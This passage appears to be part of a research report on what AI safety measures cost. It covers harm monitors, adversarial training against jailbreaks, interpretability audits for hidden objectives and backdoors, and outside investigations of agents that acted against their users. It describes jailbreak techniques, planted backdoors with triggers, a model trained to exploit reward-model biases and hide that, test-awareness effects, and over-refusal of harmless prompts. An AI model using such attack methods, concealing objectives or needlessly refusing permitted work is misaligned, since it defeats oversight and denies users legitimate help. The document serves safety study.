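Many monitors do well when the harmless prompts are obviously harmless, but some do worse when they are not. XSTest is a set of harmless prompts that sound dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a computer process. Llorente-Saguer set each monitor's threshold to allow 1% false alarms, first on ordinary instructions and then on XSTest, and measured how many harmful prompts it caught. Across three collections of harmful prompts, ShieldGemma's detection rate fell from 80–95% to 15–31%, and Latent Guard's fell from 49–76% to 31–61%. WildGuard's stayed above 97%.

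The new probe did better on XSTest than on ordinary instructions. This result is encouraging but not very precise, because XSTest has only 250 harmless prompts, so a 1% false alarm rate depends on two or three of them. The study also didn't include any jailbreak prompts.

A monitor's ranking can also change on unfamiliar data. Zhang and colleagues trained probes on one safety dataset and tested them on WildGuardMix without retraining. MultiMax was the most accurate on the original data, at 80.5%, but fell to 69% on WildGuardMix. The researchers' own two-vector probe went from 78.2% to 79%.

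### Comparing at the same false alarm rate

A model's own refusals provide a useful baseline, because they are already part of the standard safety package and cost nothing extra. Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, treated refusals as a detector and compared them with 38 versions of internal monitors on 15 open models. They set each monitor's threshold t so that

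harmless prompts flagged at t = harmless prompts the model refused

and then counted the harmful prompts that each caught. The test prompts were difficult rewordings, including harmful requests with a persuasive justification and harmless ones with alarming words. The typical model refused 4.5% of the harmless prompts.

| Detector | Harmful prompts caught |
|---|---|
| Model's own refusals | 32% |
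| Latent Guard, read at the end of the user's request | 23% |
| Best internal probe read at the same point | 36% |
| Word-count classifier that sees only the text | 24% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 40% |
| Latent Guard, read just before the reply | 44% |

Nearly all of these methods looked almost perfect on familiar kinds of prompts. On the reworded prompts, the published version of Latent Guard did worse than the model's refusals in 13 of the 15 models and did better in none.

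Activations read just before the reply largely reflect the model's decision about whether to refuse, so a jailbreak that changes the decision is likely to lower the monitor's score as well. Some of the apparent gain from reading them at this point also came from how Mishra and colleagues counted refusals, by searching replies for set phrases. In an audit of 135 replies to harmful prompts that this method had counted as answers, only 13 gave harmful help. Most of the others were partial or sanitised answers, or refusals that didn't use the set phrases.

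A reasonable objection to this comparison is that developers would run a monitor in addition to refusals, so they should care most about the harmful prompts that the model answers. Latent Guard, read just before the reply, flagged about 18% of those prompts, and Llama Guard 3 flagged 19%. Either could therefore add some protection, but it is hard to say how much because so few of the audited answers gave real help.

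The false alarm rates also match only on the harmless prompts used to set the threshold. When Mishra and colleagues set it using only harmless prompts that sound alarming, probes trained on 4,000 examples caught around 50 percentage points more harmful prompts than refusals did. But at that threshold, a linear probe flagged 59% of harmless prompts written in the style of a jailbreak, while the models refused 4% of them.

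Monitors' compute and latency are comparable only at equal detection and false-alarm rates on the same prompts. Guan and colleagues' results nearly meet this condition for the rolling probe and the fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter classifier. At one setting, each caught 92.8% of harmful answers, but the probe wrongly flagged about 33 of 483 safe answers and the classifier flagged one. A developer could bring the probe's false alarms down to the classifier's level by sending everything the probe flags to the classifier. If 6.8% of traffic needed that second check, the overhead would be about 1.7% of the guarded model's compute, compared with 25% for running the classifier on everything. That saving is about 15-fold, far smaller than the 1.5-million-fold difference between the probe and the classifier in raw operation counts. The pair would miss slightly more harmful answers than either monitor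 alone, since both have to flag an answer.

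## Training experiments: the price of adversarial training

Adversarial training takes several times as much compute per training step, but the published runs on open language models are cheap. *MixAT* (2025), which compares several methods on four models of 7 to 32 billion parameters, puts the cost at $7 to $243 per run. The greater drawback is that the models become less useful. The most robust of them refused 26–60% of XSTest's harmless but dangerous-sounding prompts, up from 2% or less before the training.

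### The objective and its two loops

Ordinary training looks for the weights that give the lowest average loss on the training examples as they stand. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, instead minimised the loss on the most damaging allowed version of each example:

min over θ of E [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ is the model's weights, x an input, y the correct output, L the loss, and E the average over the training examples. The attacker adds to the input a change δ chosen from the set S. For a photograph, S might contain every change that shifts each pixel's brightness by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255.

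One update of the weights goes as follows:

1. Pick a random change δ from S and add it to the input.
2. Run the model forward to get the loss, then backward to find how the loss responds to each input value.
3. Move δ a small step in the direction that raises the loss. If it has left S, bring it back to the nearest allowed point.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the search has taken K steps.
5. Run the model forward and backward once more on the altered input, and adjust the weights to lower the loss.

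The inner loop is the attack in steps 1 to 4. The outer loop is step 5, which is all that ordinary training does. If one forward and backward pass costs c, then

cost of one update = K × c + c = (K + 1) × c

With K = 10, an update takes 11 passes instead of one, and a training run of 100 GPU-hours becomes one of 1,100.

*Adversarial Training for Free!* (Shafahi, Xu and colleagues, 2019) gives the same rule, but its measured times are slightly lower. A seven-step run took 6.9 times as long as ordinary training, rather than the predicted 8. This is probably because an attack step needs the gradient for the input but not for the weights, which saves up to about a third of the computation in that step. With the full saving, ten-step training would take 7.7 times as long as ordinary training, so the rule's figure of 11 is closer to an upper limit than to a typical figure.

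### Image classifiers and the cheaper methods

The classic test is CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. Shafahi and colleagues' table shows what seven attack steps bought and what they cost:

| Training | Minutes | Accuracy on ordinary images | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 780 | 95.0% | 0.0% |
| Seven attack steps | 5,418 | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| "Free" method, eight repeats | 785 | 86.0% | 46.8% |

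Seven-step adversarial training raised the error rate on ordinary images from 5% to about 13%, and the attack still fooled the model more than half the time.

The "free" method removes nearly all the extra compute, but the model still loses ordinary accuracy. A single backward pass can produce gradients for both the weights and the input, so the method uses the first to train the model and the second to improve the attack. It trains on each batch eight times in a row and goes through the dataset an eighth as often, which keeps the total number of backward passes the same.

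Wong and Rice (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, reduced the attack to a single step from a random starting point. They trained a CIFAR-10 classifier to 45% accuracy under attack in 6 minutes, compared with 10 hours for the free method. The simpler attack can't explain most of this hundredfold speedup, because one attack step should double the computation needed for ordinary training, while the free method barely increases it. Wong and Rice also used standard techniques for training networks quickly, which would speed up ordinary training too. Their method can suffer from "catastrophic overfitting", in which the model keeps resisting the one-step attack but suddenly loses its resistance to longer ones.

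A robust classifier may also have to be bigger. When Mądry and colleagues trained small networks against a strong attack, some learned only to give every image the same label. A larger network costs more to run, so part of the added cost can recur with every use, even though training happens once.

### Searching over text or perturbing the model's numbers

The inner loop is harder for language models because text can't be changed by small amounts, so an attack has to swap whole tokens and test the result. R2D2, the adversarial training method introduced in *HarmBench* (2024), uses a search called GCG to find a string of tokens that gets an answer when added to a harmful request. *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues, 2024) reports that R2D2 needs 2,565 forward passes and 5 backward passes to make one adversarial example.

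Xhonneux and colleagues avoid the search with continuous adversarial training (CAT), which directly perturbs embeddings, the lists of numbers a language model uses to represent tokens. Ten gradient steps take ten forward and ten backward passes. Latent adversarial training (LAT) perturbs activations deeper in the model. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, perturbed four layers at once.

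How much cheaper this is depends heavily on the unit:

| What is counted | R2D2 | Cheaper method | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes to make one adversarial example | 2,570 | 20 (CAT) | 129 |
| Passes in the whole run | 166 million | 234,000 (CAT) | 708 |
| GPU-hours in the whole run | 128 | 13 (CAT) | 10 |
| GPU-hours in the whole run | not stated | not stated (LAT) | 36 |

The 128 GPU-hours figure is based on the 16 hours on eight A100 chips reported in *HarmBench*, and the 13 GPU-hours figure comes from *MixAT*. Xhonneux and colleagues' headline claim of a 299-fold saving is based on a different comparison, which uses the total passes for CAPO, their variant of CAT that builds the attack into preference training.

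Counting passes exaggerates the saving, because a forward pass takes less compute than a backward one, a chip can test many candidate swaps at once, and every method also spends time on ordinary training data. Sheshadri and colleagues found that, in their own work, LAT used over 700 times fewer passes than R2D2 but only about 36 times fewer GPU-hours.

Extrapolating from short timings can be even more misleading. Xhonneux and colleagues timed one R2D2 update at 1,568 seconds on a single A100 and one CAT update at 3.2 seconds. Multiplying these times by the number of updates in each run gives 871 GPU-hours for R2D2 and 0.7 for CAT, a ratio of more than 1,200. Both totals are far from what other teams recorded for complete runs, so the tenfold and 36-fold figures are more reliable.

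CAPO's totals work out to 24 passes per example, 20 of them for the ten-step attack. Training with the attack therefore takes about 6 times as many passes as training without it, rather than the 11 times calculated from the K + 1 rule, presumably because the update processes both a safe and a harmful answer. Xhonneux and colleagues say that the attack raises training time by about an order of magnitude, and that a one-step version of CAPO gave similar robustness with a slightly greater loss of usefulness.

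### What the defended models lose

MixAT, the method that gives its paper its name, combines both approaches. It rewrites a harmful request in persuasive language, which is cheap, and then perturbs the embeddings of the rewritten text. The paper's results for Zephyr-7B, an open chat model that answers most harmful requests when asked directly, put cost, capability and robustness side by side:

| Training | Cost | MMLU | MT-Bench | XSTest prompts refused | Requests that at least one attack got answered |
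|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 56.2 | 61.4 | 1.2% | 100% |
| R2D2 | $192 | 56.1 | 50.2 | 66.4% | 77.5% |
| CAT | $20 | 54.5 | 53.7 | 50.0% | 67.5% |
| LAT | $8 | 55.4 | 62.1 | 6.8% | 97.5% |
| MixAT | $11 | 55.8 | 54.3 | 26.0% | 15.0% |
| MixAT with GCG | $80 | 55.9 | 54.6 | 43.6% | 7.5% |

(MT-Bench tests conversation. The last column covers 40 harmful requests, so one request is worth 2.5 points.)

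MMLU scores alone can make the losses from adversarial training look negligible. R2D2's score fell by a tenth of a point, while its refusals of harmless prompts rose from 1% to 66%. Xhonneux and colleagues explain that the usual MMLU test leaves out the chat formatting that real users' messages have, and R2D2 had learned to refuse within that formatting. It even refused when told to tell a story, though it agreed when asked politely. MMLU also fails to reflect a loss in this version of LAT, which dropped 31 points on ARC-Easy, a test of school science.

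Spending more on adversarial training did not clearly make models more robust. Adding GCG examples to MixAT made it roughly seven times as expensive and cut the number of requests that attackers got answered from six to three out of 40, a difference that could easily be chance. When the MixAT team saved on the inner loop by making all the attacks in advance on the original model, the share of requests that attackers got answered on Llama-3-8B rose from 25% to 52.5%.

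The pattern holds for the largest model in the study, Qwen2.5-32B. Training it with MixAT cost $53 and reduced the share of requests on which attacks succeeded from 100% to 7.5%. Its MMLU score fell by 0.4 points and its MT-Bench score by 15, while its refusals of XSTest prompts rose from 1% to 53%.

Sheshadri and colleagues offer the closest comparison with standard safety training. They trained Llama-3-8B to refuse harmful requests, first in the ordinary way and then with perturbations added to the embeddings and activations, which took nine times as many passes. GCG's success rate was 3.9% after ordinary refusal training and 0.9% with the perturbations. For an attack that writes the start of the model's answer, the rates were 13.5% and 6.8%. The MMLU score was 2.6 points lower with the perturbations, in addition to any loss from the original training.

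The model still answered 99.8% of harmless requests, but GPT-4 had written those requests and they were evidently easy. In the MixAT paper's test on XSTest, a released LAT version of Llama-3-8B refused 36% of the prompts.

*CHASE* (2026) gives more detail on which prompts are affected. It trains an attacking model by reinforcement learning, then trains a defender against the attacks it finds. The defender resisted a broader range of attacks than one trained on fixed attack templates. It answered more than 60% of harmless factual questions, but refused over 70% of prompts that used figurative language, asked about a fictional character's private details, or framed something safe as a game or story. The paper defends these refusals as a strength because jailbreaks often use fictional framings. That defence is fair if the model only answers factual questions, but poor if novelists use it.

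Models that refuse more are not reliably safer. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) tested 21 models and found almost no correlation between refusing harmless requests and complying with harmful ones (r = −0.03). One model refused 41% of the harmless requests and still complied with 12% of the harmful ones. Within a single training method, however, robustness does trade off against usefulness. When Xhonneux and colleagues allowed larger perturbations, their models became more robust but less useful. MixAT's developers could adjust the same trade-off after training by scaling the learned weight changes up or down.

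### Why the search gives no guarantee

The inner loop finds a bad input, and nothing proves that it is the worst one:

loss at the input found ≤ loss at the worst input in S ≤ loss at the worst input anyone could write

Training lowers the quantity on the left. Worst-case assurance requires an upper bound on the other two, which researchers try to prove with certified methods.

Mądry and colleagues had good evidence that their search came close to the worst input in S. They restarted it from 100,000 random points for each of several images, and the final losses clustered tightly. They acknowledged that isolated, much worse points could still exist. Searching harder also lowered their robust network's accuracy on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, from 93.2% against a 40-step attack with one starting point to 89.3% against a 100-step attack with 20 starting points.

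For language models, the bigger problem is that S leaves out most of what a user could type. In *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) argue that earlier methods searched intensively around a small set of harmful prompts but missed ordinary rewordings, such as a request moved into the past tense. They tested this with a diffusion language model, which can start from a harmful answer and generate prompts that would naturally lead to it.

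The models were less robust in these tests than the 2025 figures had suggested. For Llama-3-8B trained with MixAT and GCG, at least one attack worked on 15% of requests in the developers' tests, but on 77% in Hu and colleagues' tests. Their four other attacks each succeeded at most 4% of the time, so nearly all of the difference came from the one new attack. CAT and LAT did worse in the same tests, at 88% and 94%.

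Hu and colleagues then trained on the diffusion model's prompts and added CAT's perturbations. This cut the failure rate to 36% of requests on Llama-3-8B and 18% on Qwen2.5-14B. The comparison favors their method because it trained on the same kind of prompt as the strongest attack in the test.

The new method also requires computation that isn't included in a count of training updates. Hu and colleagues generated 1,000 prompts for each of about 100 harmful behaviours, ran them all through the model being defended, graded the answers and kept the best 1,600. After training, the share of XSTest prompts answered fell from 66% to 46% for Llama and from 75% to 46% for Qwen. These rates can't be compared with MixAT's because the two studies must have scored answers differently. The undefended Llama model answered 98% of XSTest prompts in the MixAT study and 66% in this one.

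The problem is more serious if the danger comes from the model itself. In *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, Canale (2026) planted a backdoor in five sizes of Qwen2.5, using a hidden trigger that makes the model misbehave. Training that used the trigger removed the backdoor within 256 examples, but safety training without the trigger left it in place at four of the five sizes. Sheshadri and colleagues had more success removing backdoors without the trigger by using latent adversarial training (LAT), which perturbs the model's activations. LAT may therefore reach some behaviour that no search over text would find, but developers still can't tell from the training whether it has reached all such behaviour.

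### Model size and the attacker's budget

Whether adversarial training takes less compute as models grow depends on what the attacker does. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) trained text classifiers with between 7.6 million and 11.6 billion parameters against the GCG attack. Five rounds of training often cut the attack's success rate from above 90% to below 20%. Larger models needed fewer rounds but more compute in total, because each round used more.

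At every model size, if the defender doubled the compute spent on adversarial training, the attacker could restore a 2% success rate by less than doubling the compute spent on the attack. This advantage shrank as models grew, and Howe and colleagues suggest that sufficiently large models might eventually take more compute to attack than to defend. No size of model reliably resisted attacks that put the adversarial text at the start of the prompt instead of the end.

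Canale reanalysed their public data in October 2026, having registered the method in advance, and measured the compute needed to hold attack success at or below 10%:

defence compute ∝ N^0.60

where N is the number of parameters. The 95% interval for the exponent runs from 0.42 to 0.78. Over the eight sizes studied, from 7.6 million to 2.6 billion parameters, N grew about 340-fold and the defence compute about 33-fold. As a share of the compute used to pretrain the model, the cost fell from about 0.3% to 0.03%.

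This is encouraging for defenders, but it doesn't contradict Howe and colleagues, because Canale's figure assumes an attacker who always takes 128 search steps. The figure also covers only classifiers trained and tested against the same kind of attack. There are weak signs that the exponent rises with size. Canale makes no claim about frontier models, and extending the curve by another factor of several hundred would be a guess.

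*Risk Under Pressure* (2026) measures how much compute it takes to attack generative models. Reaching a 50% success rate with the GCG attack took 20 times as much compute on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model as on a half-billion-parameter one, mostly because a model 14 times the size takes more compute to run. The attacks' final success rates were similar, so the larger model was not much safer against an attacker willing to use the extra compute.

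The same paper found that later training can undo earlier safety work. One family of jailbreaks succeeded 90% of the time after reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards, more often than after the preference training that came before it. The models had only standard safety training, but a developer would be unwise to assume that adversarial training survives later training any better. Adversarial training may have to come last or be repeated after every major update.

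### The bill beside the standard package

Adversarial training can be well worth doing even without any guarantee. It cuts the success of known attacks by large factors and adds no compute when the model answers a query. A monitor does add compute, as does the approach in *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025), which gains robustness by having the model use more of it on each input. The ongoing drawback of adversarial training is false refusals, which none of these experiments measured on ordinary traffic.

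Adversarial training with MixAT took a one-off 10.5 GPU-hours on Qwen2.5-32B. Huang and colleagues' ordinary safety training took about 1.3 to 2 GPU-hours on models of the same size, using the same type of chip, so MixAT used roughly five to eight times as much compute. Both are tiny compared with the roughly 220,000 GPU-hours used in nine days of post-training for Olmo 3, another 32-billion-parameter model.

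A developer who applied adversarial training to all of its safety data would pay far more than $53. The safety share of Olmo's post-training cost an estimated $30,000 to $45,000. With ten attack steps per update, it would cost 11 times as much, or $330,000 to $495,000, which is 12–18% of the model's total compute cost. Spread over a billion queries, that is at most 0.05 cents per query, slightly less than the cost of a monitor that adds 1% to the price of a 6.7-cent exchange.

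Neither sum includes the work of finding settings that work. Xhonneux and colleagues used at least 1,904 GPU-hours for all their experiments, over 140 times what the MixAT team used for one CAT run. The MixAT team could not reproduce the released LAT model's robustness using LAT's published code. Testing also takes a lot of compute, so both groups measured robustness on only 40 harmful requests. None of the papers reports staff time.

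No frontier developer appears to have published the full cost of its adversarial training. The open experiments mostly adjust a small set of weights added to a chat model, and use at most a few hundred harmful requests. A frontier developer would have to cover many more kinds of misuse. It would also have to cover agents that read web pages and run code, which give attackers far more places to hide instructions.

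## Case reports: interpretability audits and outside investigations

Once the tools exist, a team can look inside a model for hidden goals in a few days. Building the tools can take far more resources, and building a model that is easy to inspect has taken more than any other method so far. OpenAI's 2025 attempt to build such a model needed 100 to 1,000 times the usual compute. The clearest published cost of an outside investigation is about $400,000 in API credits for six days' work, excluding wages.

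Nearly all of these figures come from single cases, which can show that somebody incurred a cost but not what such work normally costs. None of the cases below is a conclusive audit, so they can't show what one would cost either.

### Building the tools

A single activation usually helps represent many unrelated ideas, so its value means little by itself. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small extra network that rewrites a model's activations as a much longer list of features, nearly all zero for any given token. One feature might respond to French text and another to insults.

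For the activations x at one point in the model, the SAE calculates

f = φ(W₁x + b₁)

x̂ = W₂f + b₂

where f is the list of features, φ sets small values to zero, and x̂ is an attempt to rebuild the original activations from the features. Training adjusts the weights W and constants b to minimise

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (number of non-zero features)

The first term penalises lost information and the second penalises using many features at once. A high λ gives a list of features short enough for people to read, but the list leaves out more of the model's activity. An auditor who finds nothing suspicious among the features therefore can't rule out something suspicious in the activity that the SAE failed to reconstruct.

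SAEs vary widely in size. Google's open model Gemma 2 9B has 3,584 activations per token at each layer. For one layer, an SAE with 16,384 features has about 117 million parameters, and one with a million features has about 7.5 billion, nearly as many as the model itself.

The best-known public collection is Gemma Scope, a set of more than 400 SAEs for the Gemma 2 models. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) report in *Gemma Scope* that they used over 20% of the compute that trained GPT-3 and saved about 20 pebibytes of activations to disk. Google DeepMind's announcement put the compute at about 15% of that used to train Gemma 2 9B. Both percentages come to roughly 6.5 × 10²² operations, or about 45,000 GPU-hours on chips that sustain 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. At the rate of $2 per GPU-hour used for Olmo 3, that is about $90,000.

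Storage may have cost more than compute. Saving the activations lets researchers run the model once and train many SAEs on the results, but storing 20 pebibytes at a typical cloud price of $0.02 per gigabyte would cost about $450,000 a month. Google's internal cost is presumably much lower.

Gemma Scope 2, released in December 2025, covers the Gemma 3 models, which have up to 27 billion parameters. Google DeepMind reports storing about 110 petabytes of data and training over a trillion SAE parameters. At the same cloud price, the storage would cost $2.2 million a month, about five times as much as the first collection's. Google had to build a new set because an SAE, like an activation probe, fits only one model.

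These costs are for a public library that covers every layer of several models. A developer auditing one model could start by spending much less. Training a single 16,384-feature SAE on four billion tokens of Gemma 2 9B's activations would take about 50 GPU-hours, or $100, nearly all of it for running the model to get the activations. This estimate is based on operation counts, so a real run would take longer, and most projects train several SAEs before they get a good one. Building tools can cost from hundreds of dollars to millions, depending on how much of the model the auditor wants to cover.

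### Using the tools on one model

The most informative test of an audit is a game that Anthropic ran in 2025. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model to give whatever answers reward models supposedly score highly, and to keep quiet about doing so. They first trained it on documents describing 52 invented biases of reward models, such as favoring recipes that contain chocolate, and then trained it to exploit all but a few of them. The finished model exploited the remaining biases as well, which suggests that it had learned the general objective and not just the specific biases it was trained to exploit.

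Four teams who did not know about this training then had three days to work out what was wrong with the model. Three teams had the model's weights and training data, and all three found the objective, using sparse autoencoders (SAEs), searches of the training data and prompts designed to expose it. The fourth team could only send the model prompts, as an ordinary customer would, and did not find the objective.

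In labour terms, the game was cheap. A team of four people working eight hours a day for three days would use 96 hours, which at $150 an hour comes to $14,400. (Both the team size and the wage are illustrative.) The full cost also includes a share of the tools:

cost of an audit = cost of tools / number of audits that use them + staff hours × hourly cost + compute

Anthropic already had the SAEs, so the teams' hours cover only the middle term. The result also doesn't isolate the SAEs' contribution, because the successful teams had the training data too, which can be searched without interpretability tools.

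Three successes out of three are limited evidence of a high success rate. If each team with full access had only a one-half chance of success, all three would still succeed one time in eight. The comparison with restricted access depends on a single team.

The game also can't be used to estimate the cost of a conclusive audit, because the organisers had planted the objective and could tell a team when it had the right answer. A team that audits a real model for three days and finds nothing can't tell whether the model is sound or the audit was too short.

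Developers now do some of this work before releasing models, but they seldom publish how many hours it takes. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the safety report released with the model in September 2025, describes one such study. When researchers suppressed internal representations linked to recognising a test, the model misbehaved somewhat more often in some of the tests. Ordinary behavioural tests would have missed this useful evidence, but the card doesn't report the staff time needed to obtain it.

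### Automated auditors

If a language model could do the auditing, most of the labour cost would become a compute cost. Anthropic tried this on the model from its game and reported the results in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025). An agent working alone found the hidden objective in 13% of its attempts. Combining the findings of many parallel investigations raised the rate to 42% but used many times the compute.

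Repetition helps less than the arithmetic suggests. If each attempt independently had a 13% chance of success, ten attempts would include at least one correct answer 75% of the time:

1 − (1 − 0.13)¹⁰ ≈ 0.75

But the agents' answers would also include eight or nine that were wrong or incomplete, and somebody would have to pick out the right one. In a real audit, checking the answers could easily take more staff time than the agents saved.

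MINT Research's *Alignment and Control* (2026) points to another possible expense. It describes an experiment on small models with planted quirks, one involving Italian food and another involving submarines. Researchers passed the models' activations to "oracles", models that put activations into words. A language model tried to identify the quirk from those descriptions, and a second one marked its answer.

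Each oracle missed the quirk of the model it was built from and caught the other one. On the Italian-food models, an oracle built from a model with neither quirk did best, with a detection accuracy of about 0.65, and the submarine oracle reached about 0.57. A developer can save money by building the auditing tool from the model under audit, which it already has. If this result holds for larger models, a tool built that way would miss the quirks the auditor most needs to find, and the developer would have to maintain a separate model just for auditing. The experiment used models of around a billion parameters, so it is only tentative evidence about larger ones.

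### Models that are easier to inspect

Developers could also make the model itself easier to interpret. In an ordinary transformer, the design behind today's language models, almost every weight is non-zero, and each internal unit connects to thousands of others. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI forced nearly all the weights to zero during training, leaving only about one in 1,000 non-zero in their sparsest models.

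Researchers then looked for circuits, the smallest sets of connections that could still perform a simple task, such as closing quoted text in Python with the matching quotation mark. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well, and the researchers could trace some of them by hand.

The penalty is enormous. Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as ordinary models of equal ability, for both training and inference. For comparison:

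| Safety measure | Extra compute | Base |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's current misuse classifiers | About 1% | Running the guarded model |
| OpenAI's agent monitoring | About 20% | Monitored inference |
| Weight-sparse model, lower estimate | 9,900% | Training or running an equally capable ordinary model |
| Weight-sparse model, upper estimate | 99,900% | Training or running an equally capable ordinary model |

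At these rates, a sparse equivalent of Olmo 3 would cost between $275 million and $2.75 billion instead of $2.75 million. An exchange that costs 6.7 cents on an ordinary model would cost at least $6.70.

Part of the penalty comes from hardware. AI chips multiply dense grids of numbers very quickly but gain little speed when the zeros are scattered, so better software or different chips could reduce the penalty. It could also grow, since the experiments used small models trained on Python code and nobody has built a sparse model anywhere near the frontier. For now, it is probably more practical to train a small sparse model alongside an ordinary one and use it to help explain what the ordinary one does, an approach Gao and colleagues explore at the end of their paper. The penalty then applies only to the small model.

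### Six days at OpenAI

The best account of the resources an outside investigation uses concerns the Hugging Face breach of July 2026. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe their staffing, access and spending in unusual detail. Wijk and Cotra work for METR. Greenblatt, the chief scientist of the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, worked on contract to METR.

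They planned to spend two days at OpenAI. The company invited them back twice, partly because their early drafts had pointed out gaps in the data, and they spent a total of six days on site between 29 July and 16 August. They published on 26 August, four weeks after agreeing the terms.

| Resource | Amount |
|---|---|
| Investigators | 3 |
| Days on site | 6, over three visits |
| API credits used | About $400,000 |
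| OpenAI researchers interviewed in some depth | 9 |
| Agent transcripts | About 1,300 |
| Payment from OpenAI | None |

The credits paid for copies of GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, because people could not have read them in the time available. If the transcripts averaged three million tokens each, they would contain about 2.9 billion words in total, and a person reading 250 words a minute would need almost 100 working years to read them.

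Both money and processing speed limited the analysis. OpenAI first let the investigators process 40 million tokens a minute, then raised the cap to 180 million and finally to 400 million. If their tokens cost $1 per million on average, $400,000 would have bought 400 billion tokens, which would take a week of non-stop use to process at the first cap and 17 hours at the last. Without the increases, the investigators might have run out of time before using all their credits.

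OpenAI's own cybersecurity classifiers also interfered with the work at first, and Wijk and colleagues call the version without them crucial. These false refusals hindered people doing safety work, a problem that no test on ordinary traffic would detect.

The investigators paid for extensive AI analysis but still could not be certain of the results. The analysis agents wrote well over a thousand pages, which were often hard to understand and didn't always highlight the most important findings. Some of the agents' errors went unnoticed for a while, and the investigators expect others remain. Perrigo (2026) reports in *OpenAI's Models Went Rogue. Investigating Them Required More AI* that the investigators warned that relying on AI in this way could weaken the investigation. GPT-5.6 Sol helped with the analysis and was also one of the models under investigation, so the work lacked the separation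 between the monitoring model and the monitored model that trusted monitoring aims for.

The scope was also narrow. The investigators answered seven agreed questions about a period of less than three weeks. They did not examine how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, how well the safeguards had worked or whether OpenAI's planned fixes would help. They couldn't run the main model involved because OpenAI had cut off access to it after the incident. The $400,000 therefore paid for a partial account of one incident and is a poor basis for budgeting a full audit.

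The $400,000 figure is also a poor guide to a typical price because this incident was among the largest of its kind, and most would leave far less material to read. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* notes that METR had documented 44 cases in which agents acted against their users' intentions. Investigating all 44 at $400,000 each would cost $17.6 million, but many would probably need only a fraction of the $400,000.

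### The price of a fuller study

METR reportedly estimated in an October 2026 proposal that a rigorous two-month study would cost more than $10 million. That figure is second-hand, so it is worth checking against a rough calculation.

The August investigation used about $67,000 of credits per day on site. At that rate, 42 working days would cost $2.8 million. Labour would add only about $150,000, assuming three people worked full-time for two months (about 1,000 hours) at $150 an hour.

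The rest depends on how much of METR's wish list the study covers. According to The Decoder, METR wants investigators to be able to run the models involved, interview staff and use AI classifiers to search the training data for similar behaviour. For the most thorough studies, it also wants ablation tests, in which the developer retrains a model without part of the data to see whether the behaviour disappears.

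Searching a trillion tokens of training data would cost $800,000 at Claude Haiku 3.5's price of $0.80 per million tokens. Ablations could cost more. DeepSeek-R1's post-training took 147,000 GPU-hours, so at $2 per GPU-hour, repeating it once would cost about $294,000 and running ten variants would cost about $2.9 million.

Together these come to about $6.7 million, based on a training run from early 2025. A leading developer's current runs are probably much larger, so a study that includes retraining could plausibly cost more than $10 million. A study without retraining could cost much less, but investigators would have trouble establishing what caused the behaviour.

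### Unpaid work and donated credits

The $400,000 is an estimate of credits used, and the investigation's true cost could be higher or lower. Supplying the credits probably cost OpenAI less than their face value, but the figure leaves out all labour. Three people working six eight-hour days would total 144 hours, or about $22,000 at $150 an hour. If they worked full-time for the four weeks before publication, the total would be 480 hours, or $72,000. OpenAI's staff also sat for interviews and assembled several datasets during what the report calls an unusually busy period, and nobody has published their hours.

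Other METR projects show how much skilled time this kind of work takes. METR's *Updates* page lists two exercises in which its staff attacked a company's system for monitoring its own agents:

| Project | People | Time | Working days in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's agent monitoring, March 2026 | 1 | Three weeks | 15 |
| OpenAI's agent monitoring, October 2026 | 2 | Three weeks | 30 |
| Hugging Face incident, August 2026 | 3 | Six days on site | 18 |

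Each of the two monitoring exercises found several new vulnerabilities. At $150 an hour, the labour would have cost $18,000 for one and $36,000 for the other, very little compared with the cost of running the monitors. The exercises tested only part of a safety system, so these figures are not estimates of what it would cost to show that a model is safe.

METR refuses payment from the companies it assesses, so donors pay its investigators' wages. It raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. If outside investigations became routine, either donors would have to give much more or the companies would have to start paying, which would put the investigators' independence at risk. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists financial and operational independence among its requirements for evaluators.

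Donated resources already complicate outside assessors' independence. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic supplied the METR team with company equipment and workspace. This saves METR money and allows closer inspection, but it also means that Anthropic controls the tools used to assess it. In November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR and the interpretability company Goodfire. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the terms fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised.

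Outside investigators also depend on companies' goodwill for access. Wijk and colleagues stand by their conclusions, but acknowledge that while editing their report and negotiating redactions, they kept in mind that harsh treatment might discourage companies from inviting investigators in. An investigator who could demand access would not have to weigh that risk. Any resulting loss of frankness does not appear in a budget.

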